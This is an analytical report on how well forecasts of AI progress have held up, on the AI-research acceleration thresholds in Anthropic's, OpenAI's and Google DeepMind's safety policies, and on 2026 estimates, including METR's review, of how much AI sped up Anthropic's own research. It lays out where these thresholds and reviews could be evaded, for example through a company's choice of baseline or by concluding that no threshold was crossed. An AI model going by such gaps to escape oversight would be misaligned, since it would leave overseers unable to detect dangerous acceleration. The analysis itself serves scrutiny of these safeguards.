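| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The Olympiad result was a surprise of 5.4 bits to the superforecasters and 3.5 bits to the experts. All four outcomes depended on better language models, so the superforecasters' probabilities should not be multiplied as if the outcomes were independent, which would give 1 in 32,000. If the same scenarios would have produced all four outcomes, the superforecasters could have given the combination a probability as high as 2.3% without contradicting their individual forecasts.

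These forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies, so they weren't simply timid about technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

Experienced forecasters may not provide a better baseline than a fitted line. On the 38 questions with known outcomes, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast was much more accurate but still didn't beat the rule. This is weak evidence about AI in particular, because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which suit simple rules.

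Forecasts from FRI's more recent panel, the one Murphy and colleagues describe, have also tended to be too low. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, its members predicted the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. According to FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for members of the public. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

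In under three weeks, the record covered nearly nine-tenths of the rise that experts expected, measured in doublings. Part of that apparent speed reflects a delay in publication, since Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview before the survey began but METR had not yet published its result. The question covers the year's longest horizon and stays open until the end of December, so later models can raise the answer but not lower it. The public's median is therefore already too low unless METR revises its estimate, and the record needs to rise by only a tenth to reach the experts' median. Given the stronger models that companies have released since, the final figure will probably exceed all three medians. That alone wouldn't be a great surprise, because a forecaster expects a result above the median half the time.

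Another of the panel's forecasts is harder to judge. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a survey wave in which the median forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of very difficult programming problems, was 14%. GPT-5.2 scored 33%, but on an earlier set of problems. This suggests that the forecast was too low but doesn't prove it, because a model may have seen older problems in training and newer ones may be harder.

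### A forecast that was too high

The AI Futures Project, by contrast, predicted faster progress for 2025 than occurred. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might take over AI research in 2027. In the project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo estimated how fast reality had moved relative to each of the scenario's quantitative predictions. Their overall estimate was about 65% of the predicted pace.

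The clearest shortfall was in programming. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the expected gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly higher than predicted, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion.

The figure of 0.65 depends on how the predictions are combined. Counting all 15 equally gives an average of 0.75 and a median of 0.84, while averaging within categories first gives 0.58 to 0.66. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to use categories because seven of the predictions were about computing power, and they didn't want those to dominate. A more basic problem is deciding what counts as the forecast. The 80% time horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a trajectory from their April 2025 model, which is about on schedule, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve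 they had originally published, which contained an error.

A scenario is also not a distribution. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* explains that 2027 was the authors' most likely year and not their median. The scenario has AI matching the best human programmers in March 2027, but Lifland's own median for that milestone was 2030, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). At 65% of the scenario's pace, the 23 months from April 2025 to March 2027 become 35, and the milestone arrives around March 2028. Progress that lagged behind the scenario was therefore, if anything, ahead of Lifland's median. (This is rough, because his median also allowed for progress slowing down later.)

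In the summer of 2025, AI did something to which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance. Readers who had taken AI 2027 as their baseline were watching the same companies, but saw programming scores barely move. GPT-5, released that August, was close to the existing trend on the Epoch index.

Later assessments put progress closer to the pace in AI 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note in July 2026 that put it nearer 75% of the scenario's pace, and in August the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave 70% to 90%. Some of that rise may come from a change in the list of predictions, since the August grading dropped those about mid-2025 benchmarks, which included the worst miss. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, from METR's estimate for Anthropic, that AI's speedup of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario, after being behind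 schedule in February. Naam, however, found that the real research tasks AI could complete at OpenAI were much shorter than the scenario implied, and that the gap grew between June and October 2026.

### The age of a forecast

A forecast that nobody updates behaves like a fixed baseline. The forecasters in the 2022 tournament stopped revising on 31 October of that year, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. That was more than four months before the release of GPT-4 and seventeen months before the change of pace that Epoch AI dates to April 2024. The forecasters could not have known about either, so several of their misses may amount to one failure to foresee faster progress. An analyst who treats each miss as new evidence would then be counting the same speedup more than once.

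The survey about 2025 shows how quickly forecasts can become outdated. While people were still answering, OpenAI announced results for its o3 model that raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that 138 forecasters answered before o3 and 275 answered after. The earlier group's median for the end of 2025 was about 30% below the eventual score, and the later group's was about 10% above it. The outcome was therefore an upward surprise only relative to the earlier forecasts. Epoch AI, whose own tests gave o3 a best score of 18.7%, suggests that the later group overreacted slightly.

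A recent forecast can still rest on an older estimate of the pace. The FRI panel's expert median of 3.4 hours for the end of 2026 implies a doubling about every seven months from April 2026, which was METR's original estimate for the years since 2019. By then, several analysts put the doubling time near four months, which would have led to a forecast of about 6.4 hours. The experts also gave 2030 as their median year for an 80% horizon of eight hours, which would take only about one and a quarter more doublings over three or four years. Medians from separate questions may not reflect any one person's view, but many panellists seem to have expected the trend to slow sharply.

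Updating forecasts often fixes this, but it brings the weakness of a trailing baseline because each update absorbs the latest gains. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Results that would have astonished Lifland in January were roughly what he expected by April. Forecasters who update regularly can still be surprised. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave a 50% chance that AI would make human AI researchers unnecessary before 2029. By 10 November, he and his co-authors all thought it would probably happen in 2027.

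Expert opinion can also shift when the pace of progress doesn't. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026*, recalls that in October 2025 many people thought GPT-5 was a flop and were pushing back their predictions for advanced AI. Two months later, Claude Opus 4.5 had reversed the mood, yet the Epoch index rose at roughly the same pace throughout. Someone who recorded a forecast that October could therefore have been surprised by the winter's progress even though it was on trend.

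### Which forecast to score

If people acted on the first forecast, that forecast should be scored. A company that planned its security in 2024 around what it expected of AI in 2026 needs to know how wrong that expectation was, and later revisions don't help it. The latest forecast is better for deciding whether a new result differs from current expectations. But forecasting gets easier as the date approaches, and a forecast made the day before a release will rarely be far off. A forecaster who updates weekly would therefore look better than an equally skilled one who updates yearly.

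A sensible compromise is to fix the lead time, for example by always scoring the forecast that stood six months before the result. This works like a trailing baseline with a six-month gap. It keeps the forecaster's later adjustments from erasing the surprise and makes forecasts comparable from year to year. The first forecast should also stay on record, for the same reason that an old reference period should.

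A third possibility is to check the size of the revisions, which has an exact standard for yes-or-no questions. If a well-calibrated forecaster starts with a probability of *p*, the squared revisions up to the final answer should add up to *p*(1 − *p*) on average. For an event that starts at 20%, that is 0.16. A forecaster who goes from 20% to 60%, back to 20%, up to 60%, back to 20% and then to zero has a total of 0.68. One such path could be bad luck, but a forecaster whose average over many questions is well above the standard is overreacting to news, and one whose average is well below it is reacting too little.

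A group's average forecast can conceal most of the change in its members' individual forecasts. FRI asked 264 experts and superforecasters in 2025 and again in 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is at level 8. The experts' average rose by 0.20 levels and the superforecasters' by 0.39. Across both groups, 15% of participants raised their forecasts by more than a full level, and 11% lowered theirs by more than a full level.

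The main problem with scoring revisions is that people also revise when they find their own mistakes. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's new forecasting model put the full automation of coding 3 to 5 years later than its old one had. Its authors attributed the change in their views more to better modelling of automated research than to new evidence, so treating the revision as a surprise would have suggested a dramatic slowdown that nobody had observed. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz similarly complains that people should have made many of the November 2026 revisions months earlier. Forecasters who revise should therefore give their reasons separately. The April 2026 update did this fairly well by listing new AI models that had continued the fast trend, METR's switch to a new set of tasks, and the authors' reanalysis of old results. Only the new AI models were fresh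 evidence that AI had improved.

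## Acceleration thresholds in AI companies' safety policies

A company that writes a baseline into its safety policy says in advance that crossing it will matter, whereas forecasters can revise theirs freely. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for AI systems that speed up AI research, because faster research could produce dangerous abilities before anyone has prepared for them. The companies use different measures and reference periods, and Anthropic has rewritten its definition three times.

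### Anthropic's four definitions

"Dramatic acceleration" first appeared as a threshold in version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). The measure was effective compute, the computing power used to train a model, adjusted upwards for methods that get more out of it. Progress would cross the threshold if the effective compute of the world's most capable model grew as much in one year as in "two years of the average rate of progress" between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic could act on an observed or a projected gain.

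Anthropic put the average growth at 35-fold a year, the product of 4.2-fold from more computing power, 2.8-fold from more efficient algorithms and 3-fold from improvements after training. Over two years, this compounds to 35 × 35, or 1,225-fold, which Anthropic rounded to about 1,000. The factor of 3 for improvements after training was an informal estimate, and squaring magnifies any error in it. If the true factor was 2, the threshold should have been about 550-fold, and if it was 4, about 2,200-fold.

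A company could meet this test even if AI wasn't responsible for the progress. If methods had improved at their usual rate and the company had used about 120 times as much computing power as the year before, the total would have reached 1,000-fold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, kept the same test.

In version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic stopped using effective compute and instead asked whether a model "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the pace of progress or only doubling researchers' productivity, and Anthropic replied that it meant doubling the pace. The difference is large because research also needs computing power. If the relationship that Todd used for Mythos holds at higher levels, doubling productivity raises the pace only 1.3-fold, and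 doubling the pace takes a sixfold gain in productivity.

In April, version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) clarified the threshold and removed the historical reference period. The threshold now required Anthropic to observe or expect "double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities", compared with the rate it would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions to AI R&D". It also had to be plausible that the doubling was "substantially attributable to the automation of research and/or engineering", so that the trend "could lead to even greater acceleration". Anthropic described the revision as mostly a clarification, but it substantially changed the baseline, from the recorded progress of 2018 to 2024 to an estimate of how fast AI would have progressed without AI's help, which nobody can observe.

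The fourth definition is in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 8 July. Progress must now be twice as fast as both the expected rate without significant AI contributions, as before, and "the fastest rate of extended progress" that Anthropic has observed without such contributions. "Extended" means over at least three model generations. The trend must also seem likely to lead to further acceleration, whereas in April the policy required only that it could.

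In versions 3.1 and 3.4, a model also crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks AI self-improvement alongside biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. It has two levels of concern, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the Critical level as capability that could open up unprecedented routes to severe harm. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a LessWrong post, quotes the Critical definition for self-improvement from version 2 of the framework, published in April 2025. A model can reach this level either by being a superhuman research scientist or by "causing a generational model improvement" in "1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress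 in 2024", and doing so "sustainably for several months".

OpenAI gives the step from its o1 model to o3 as an example of a generation, and four weeks as an example of the faster time. Four weeks is a fifth of the roughly twenty weeks between the full release of o1 in December 2024 and the release of o3 in April 2025, but most of that interval fell in 2025. Only fourteen weeks passed between the preview of o1 in September 2024 and the announcement of o3 that December, and a fifth of that is under three weeks.

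Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, sets an acceleration threshold without numbers. A model reaches "ML R&D acceleration level 1" if it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and AI progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates" as a result. A higher level applies to a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. According to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the main changes in this version were earlier tracking of some risks and better security against misuse.

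| Policy | Measure | Reference period | Multiple | Required duration | Must AI be the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0 to 2.2 (from October 2024) | Effective compute of the world's most capable model | Early 2018 to early 2024 | 2 | One year, observed or projected | Implied, but not part of the test |
| Anthropic 3.0 (February 2026) | "AI progress" | 2018 to 2024 | 2 | One year | Yes |
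| Anthropic 3.1 (April 2026) | Aggregate AI capabilities | None; the pace expected without significant AI contributions | 2 | None given | Plausibly, in substantial part |
| Anthropic 3.4 (July 2026) | Aggregate AI capabilities | As in 3.1, and also the fastest extended pace seen without significant AI contributions | 2 | None given for the new pace | Plausibly, in substantial part |
| OpenAI 2 (April 2025) | Time taken by one generation of models | 2024 | 5 | "Several months" | Yes |
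| Google DeepMind 3.1 (April 2026) | "AI progress" | "Historical rates" | "Substantially" | None given | Yes |

### One pace, several verdicts

None of these definitions specifies a capability index, so the Epoch Capabilities Index is only a proxy for whatever measure the companies would use. Suppose the best score on the index rises by 20 points in a year, and everyone agrees that automated research caused the rise. The table compares this pace with three reference periods. The figure for 2024 is the rise in the highest score from GPT-4's 126.2 at the start of the year to o1's 142.7.

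| Reference period | Points a year | Rate ratio | Twice as fast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted trend, December 2021 to April 2024 | 8.3 | 2.4 | Yes |
| Calendar year 2024 | 16.5 | 1.2 | No |
| Fitted trend, April 2024 to December 2025 | 15.5 | 1.3 | No |

The first row is the index's closest match to Anthropic's old reference period of 2018 to 2024. A fixed period can't drift, and Anthropic could not have avoided crossing the threshold by choosing a more convenient year. But ordinary progress can cross a threshold based on a fixed period. Double the first row's rate of 8.3 points a year is 16.6, and the index rose at 14.9 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, so progress only had to be about a ninth faster to reach it. Most of the speedup came with reasoning models, long before anyone claimed that AI was doing much of the research. Anthropic therefore had a good reason to abandon the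 fixed period, even though doing so made the threshold harder for outsiders to check.

Under version 3.4, whether the threshold has been crossed depends on when AI began to contribute significantly to AI research. If that happened in 2026, the trend from April 2024 to December 2025 counts as progress without AI, and the pace must reach 31 points a year. If it happened in early 2024, only the older trend counts, and 16.6 points a year could be enough, provided the pace expected without AI is no higher. The policy gives no date and doesn't define "significant". A company that didn't want to be judged to have crossed the threshold could argue that AI's contribution was negligible until recently.

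Using the fastest past pace as the baseline also raises the threshold because of measurement error. Suppose the true pace was always 15 points a year, and Anthropic has measured it over six separate periods, each with a standard error of 3 points. The fastest measured pace will be about 19 on average, so doubling it would take 38 points a year instead of 30. Requiring three model generations is meant to exclude brief spurts, but it doesn't help much if each new release counts as a generation, since Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview all appeared within about five months.

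OpenAI's threshold is far higher. Five times the 2024 pace would be about 82 points a year, more than twice the distance from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5. If OpenAI had used the trend before April 2024 as its baseline, the threshold would have been about 42 points a year. The wait for confirmation adds to the problem, because at the threshold pace, three months of progress would equal 15 months at the 2024 pace, and six months would equal 30.

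The LessWrong post calls this threshold too permissive and impossible to measure. It proposes that OpenAI should halt when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months, as evaluated by an independent body. An advantage of a threshold on the level of capability is that it needs no reference period. But two months is about 340 working hours, roughly twenty times the length at which METR stopped trusting its older set of tasks. The proposed threshold would also stop development at a fixed level of capability even if progress had never accelerated. If the time horizon doubled every four months, it would grow from 16 hours to two months in about a year and a half.

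Google DeepMind's wording fits any row of the table, since a ratio of 1.3 might count as substantial and a ratio of 2.4 might not. The phrase "has been used" also means a model can reach the level only after the acceleration has happened, whereas Anthropic can act on an acceleration it expects. Google DeepMind partly makes up for this with "alert thresholds", which are meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. If a model reaches an alert threshold but still seems far from the critical level, the company may move the alert threshold.

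### Faster, and faster because of AI

The pace of AI progress could double because companies spend more on chips or hire more researchers. That would still leave governments less time to prepare, but the speedup would end when the money ran out. Anthropic's threshold is aimed at a speedup that could reinforce itself, with better AI accelerating the research that produces still better AI. Distinguishing the two requires a counterfactual estimate of how fast AI would now be improving without AI's help.

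In four invented cases, an index used to rise by 15 points a year, which was also its fastest pace without AI's help.

| What changed | Pace now | Pace now without AI | Twice the past pace? | Twice the pace without AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More computing power | 30 | 30 | Yes | No |
| AI offsets a slowdown | 15 | 7.5 | No | Yes |
| More computing power and AI | 30 | 20 | Yes | No |
| AI alone | 30 | 15 | Yes | Yes |

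Anthropic rewrote the threshold in July because of cases like the second row. Under the April wording, the company could have declared a dramatic acceleration while AI was still improving at its old pace. It now says that this would not count, since AI's help might keep offsetting the slowdown indefinitely. That is reasonable, but AI's help could also begin to outweigh the slowdown. If the pace without AI's help stopped falling at 7.5 points a year, and that help then grew from a factor of two to a factor of four, the actual pace would jump from 15 to 30 points a year. Anyone tracking only the actual pace would have had no warning, although AI's help had been giving twice the pace possible without it for some time.

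In the third row, the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 10 of the 15 extra points, but the pace is only 1.5 times what it would have been without AI. Whether this crosses Anthropic's threshold depends on whether "the rate we'd expect" without AI includes the effect of the extra computing power. If it does, the threshold is not crossed. If the phrase means the old trend continued, the threshold is crossed, because the pace has doubled and AI is a substantial part of the reason. The second reading seems more natural, because Anthropic separately requires that the doubling not be mainly due to other factors such as computing power or headcount, and the first reading would make that requirement almost unnecessary.

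Measuring how much work AI does is not enough to establish how much faster research is than it would be without AI. Fortune (2026) reports that in mid-August, AI agents at OpenAI's research organisation did 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labour. If an agent's day is worth half a human one, total research effort is about 2.6 times what the humans provide alone, and Todd's relationship between effort and pace implies that research is about 1.4 times as fast. If an agent's day is worth a tenth of a human one, research is only 1.1 times as fast. Even if the two were worth the same, research would be about 1.7 times as fast, still short of a doubling.

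### METR's review of May 2026

The difficulty of estimating AI's contribution was already apparent in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, where the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR reviewed this argument in May, before its review of the mid-July models, and found that the evidence did not adequately support it.

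Part of the evidence was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the survey revealed little about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had found that people answer such surveys inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative.

METR's more basic criticism was that the argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI could automate research fully. A rough calculation shows how that could happen. Doubling the pace takes a sixfold gain in productivity on Todd's figures. AI could provide this by doing five-sixths of the researchers' work in almost no time, while people still did the remaining sixth at their usual speed. An evaluator who asked only whether the model could replace the whole research staff would correctly answer no and miss the doubling. (The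 real bottlenecks may be worse than this, since the last sixth could contain the hardest decisions.)

METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it relied on evidence from after the model's release, including its own evaluations and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. METR would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone. It recommended larger and more detailed surveys, and other measures that would give earlier warning. By then Anthropic's policy treated full automation and acceleration as separate ways to cross the threshold, so the shortcoming was more in the evidence than in the policy.

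### Who decides, and what follows

Anthropic's experts draft each Risk Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for implementing the policy, make the final decision and share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The same two officials propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the trust. An external review is required only if a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public report omits information that matters for judging the risk, although the trust can also request one. Anthropic can therefore avoid a required review by concluding that a model hasn't crossed the threshold, even though that conclusion most needs checking.

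Google DeepMind leaves the decision to its internal governance bodies. It may use its own research progress as evidence, on the grounds that no outsider is likely to put more effort into speeding up AI research than Google does. That progress is probably the best evidence available, but outsiders mostly can't see it.

The consequences of crossing Anthropic's threshold have also changed. Version 2.2 required, at a minimum, security strong enough to stop a state from stealing the model. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, the newer policy commits the company to pursuing the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, though Anthropic says those goals are not hard commitments. Anthropic also promises to delay development if it can't make a strong case that the risk is contained, but only while it has a clear lead or while every competitor with similar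 models can make such a case.

A false alarm does less harm when crossing a threshold has milder consequences, which weakens the case for requiring progress to double against two baselines at once. Anthropic suggests that it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding requirements. If such a threshold compared progress with the pace of a named period, regardless of what caused the change, outsiders could check it without estimating a counterfactual.

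## The 2026 estimates of acceleration at Anthropic

Anthropic's policy sets its threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress. In 2026, estimates of the company's speedup ranged from 1.3-fold to more than fourfold. Most used the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index. Both indexes put models on a single scale, but the AECI can include results from Anthropic's internal tests and unreleased models.

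Anthropic expresses acceleration as a slope ratio. An analyst picks a breakpoint, estimates the slope of the scores on each side of it and divides the later slope by the earlier one:

$$\text{slope ratio}=\frac{\text{points a year after the breakpoint}}{\text{points a year before the breakpoint}}$$

This is a rate ratio in which the reference period ends, and the test window begins, at the breakpoint.

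### The jump at Mythos Preview

For Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, the ratio depended heavily on the breakpoint.

| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Moving the breakpoint by ten weeks hardly changed the earlier slope but more than doubled the later one. With a cutoff of 2, Mythos Preview would have set off an alarm if the breakpoint was at Opus 4.6, but not if it was at Opus 4.5.

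The later slope is unstable because it covers only the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Converting the gain between them to a yearly rate multiplies any error by six. Suppose these two models alone determine the slope, and each score has an independent standard error of 2 points, about what Epoch AI's interval for Claude Fable 5 implies. The slope then has a standard error of 17 points a year, and the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 2.2 to 6.4. Even the bottom of that range is well above 1, so Anthropic's models probably improved unusually fast in those two months. This does not show whether they would keep improving at that rate.

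At 4.28 times the old pace, two months bring about eight and a half months of progress. Like Todd, Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested extra computing power as a cause, citing leaked information that Mythos Preview belonged to a new tier of models, called Capybara, that were larger and smarter than the Opus models. If so, progress might later slow again, though perhaps not all the way to the old pace. It also suggested that Anthropic may optimise its models more for its internal benchmarks, which would make them look better on its own index than on Epoch AI's.

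Later models could show whether the gain was a jump or the start of an acceleration. At 67.4 points a year, the index gains 11.2 points in two months, compared with 2.6 at the old pace. The table shows how the average pace since Opus 4.6 would have changed if progress after Mythos Preview had returned to the old pace or settled at twice that pace.

| Months since Opus 4.6 | Ratio if the old pace returned | Ratio if the pace stayed doubled |
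|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| 8 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 12 | 1.5 | 2.4 |

The ratio of 4.28 was therefore bound to fall unless Anthropic made another jump of the same size every two months. A fall would not have shown that the acceleration had ended.

dprkay (2026) points out in *dprkay's Shortform* on LessWrong that Opus 4.7 was much weaker than Mythos Preview, which further complicates the estimates. Such a model would affect a trend fitted to every model but not one fitted only to record scores. If Anthropic had released a model 5 points weaker than Mythos Preview on the same day, fitting the later slope to both would have lowered the slope from 67 points a year to 52 and the ratio from 4.3 to 3.3, even though the best model was unchanged.

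### METR's eleven weeks inside the company

By autumn more models were available, and METR had access to some unreleased ones. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training methods and computing power, internal surveys, forecasts for future models and about 15 interviews with key staff. In a few cases it withheld information it considered too sensitive. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models.

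In return for this access, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely and state whether they depended on redacted material. It acknowledges that much of that material had several plausible interpretations, and that both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to fit it together. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment more than they should on a question this important.

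The main published figure is a slope ratio of 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), with the breakpoint in October 2025. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR found Anthropic had made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years before it.

METR's broader judgment also draws on the redacted evidence. Most of the staff on the project thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. This range is wider than the statistical interval because it allows for mistakes in the method as well as variation in the scores.

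These are the main estimates made during the year:

| Published | Estimate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| April, for Mythos Preview | 1.86 or 4.28 | AECI, with a break at Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6 |
| August, Anthropic's public risk report | Below 2 | Leading indicators |
| September, Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5 | Anthropic's estimate |
| Autumn, Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 | AECI |
| November, METR | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | AECI, including new unreleased models |
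| November, METR | About 2 (1.3 to 3) | Judgment based on all the evidence |

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR says its estimate of 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 system card because METR included data from new models that Anthropic hadn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively.

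The rise from 1.7 to 1.9 is small. If the earlier slope was about 15 points a year, the rise amounts to only 3 points by October, which is within the likely error of a single score. The unreleased models matter more for the shape of the trend, since they extend it about half a year beyond Mythos Preview.

But their dates have to be comparable with those of older models. Suppose Anthropic usually releases a model two months after finishing its training. If a chart dated the older models by release and the latest one by the end of training, 14 months of progress would appear to take 12, which would raise the apparent pace by a sixth.

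Epoch AI's public index allows a rough check that doesn't depend on Anthropic's internal data. Anthropic's score rose from 130.0 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to 149.9 with Opus 4.5 in November 2025, or 14 points a year. It then rose to 162.5 with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, or about 23 points a year, which is 1.7 times as fast. If the second period ends instead with Claude Opus 5's 161.6 in July, the pace is about 18 points a year, only 1.3 times as fast as in the first period. These ratios are approximate because the scores come from different editions of the index. The public data are consistent with METR's conclusion that Anthropic sped up, but don't show by how much.

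### A step, a slope or both

People who doubt the acceleration can point to Anthropic's released models. If Mythos Preview was a one-off jump of 8.6 points, and progress was otherwise as fast as before, the index would have gained about 24 points in a year instead of 15.7. The jump alone would then produce a ratio of 1.5, which is at the bottom of METR's interval, without any lasting change of pace.

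To test this idea, dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart with different trend lines. A jump alone didn't fit, because the trend across the newest models was still too steep. A jump at Mythos Preview fitted well when the slope after it was 1.63 times the earlier slope. Starting the steeper slope ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to give researchers time to benefit from the model, raised the ratio to 1.69.

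Most of the acceleration remains even with these fits. Between April and October, the old pace would have added about 8 points, and METR's later slope of about 29 points a year would have added 14 or 15. That difference of 6 or 7 points is about the full width of Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it. But dprkay worked from a published chart with large error bars and chose the alternative lines after seeing the data.

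The recent trend is even steeper without the Mythos models. The Opus models have been improving at 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. The two trends can't both continue for long, since the smaller Opus models would soon overtake the larger Mythos ones. One explanation is that Anthropic can train Opus models on Mythos outputs, in which case they would catch up quickly and then slow down. The steepest line on the chart may therefore overstate the company's underlying pace.

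Another objection is that growth in the years before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR itself lists a low growth rate in 2023–2025 as one reason it might have overestimated the acceleration. If Anthropic's normal pace was 25% higher than those years suggest, the ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.5, and if it was 46% higher, the ratio falls to 1.3.

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests why the earlier pace may have been low. When reasoning models appeared in 2024, the pace of the whole frontier roughly doubled, but this was mostly OpenAI's doing. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. The frontier as a whole had not doubled its pace twice and reached four times the old rate. Each company had doubled its pace once, at different times, which let Anthropic catch up with OpenAI. nostalgebraist therefore asks why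 the speedup METR found shouldn't simply be the effect of large-scale reasoning training, reaching Anthropic a year late.

This seems the most serious objection to METR's conclusion, because those who raise it can accept the steeper slope and dispute only what it means. It also fits the public record, in which the industry's frontier stayed close to its existing trend in 2026 while Anthropic moved up from behind. However, it makes it hard to explain why Anthropic took so long to benefit, since the company had been releasing reasoning models well before late 2025. The objection would be much weaker if Anthropic's pace kept rising after the effect of a single new training method should have levelled off.

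METR could also have underestimated the acceleration. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, which reprints METR's text in German on uncutnews.ch, lists signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months. A ratio of 1.9 is an average over the year since October 2025. If the pace had climbed steadily from its old level, it would have reached 2.8 times that level by the end of the year. dprkay suspects a smaller rise, with a ratio nearer 1.5 for much of 2026 and about 2 only recently.

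The choice of tasks could bias the result in either direction. METR notes that the AECI has sometimes risen more slowly than AI's effects in the real world. But the index concentrates on tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the gain in ordinary work. Naam complains that Anthropic hasn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's on real research tasks, so outsiders can't check whether its models have improved at the same rate on those tasks.

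### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR attributes roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with Anthropic's research, but stresses that this number is very uncertain. The 80% applies only to the increase in pace. If Anthropic is now moving at twice its old pace, AI accounts for 0.8 of the additional 1.0. Without AI's help, the company would still be moving at 1.2 times its old pace, so AI makes it 2/1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast as it would otherwise be.

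The attribution rests on different evidence from the slope ratio, because a chart of scores can show that progress sped up but not why. METR therefore had to rule out other causes and ask how much AI was helping.

METR most firmly rules out faster growth in the computing power used for training as a cause. Extra computing power may still contribute to capability gains, but Anthropic was already using more of it every year before October 2025, so only a faster increase could explain an acceleration. dprkay wonders whether the finding covers the jump at Mythos Preview or only the steeper slope. If Mythos Preview used an exceptionally large amount of computing power and Opus 4.7 and 4.8 used unusually little, computing power could have caused the jump even if the long-run trend looked normal.

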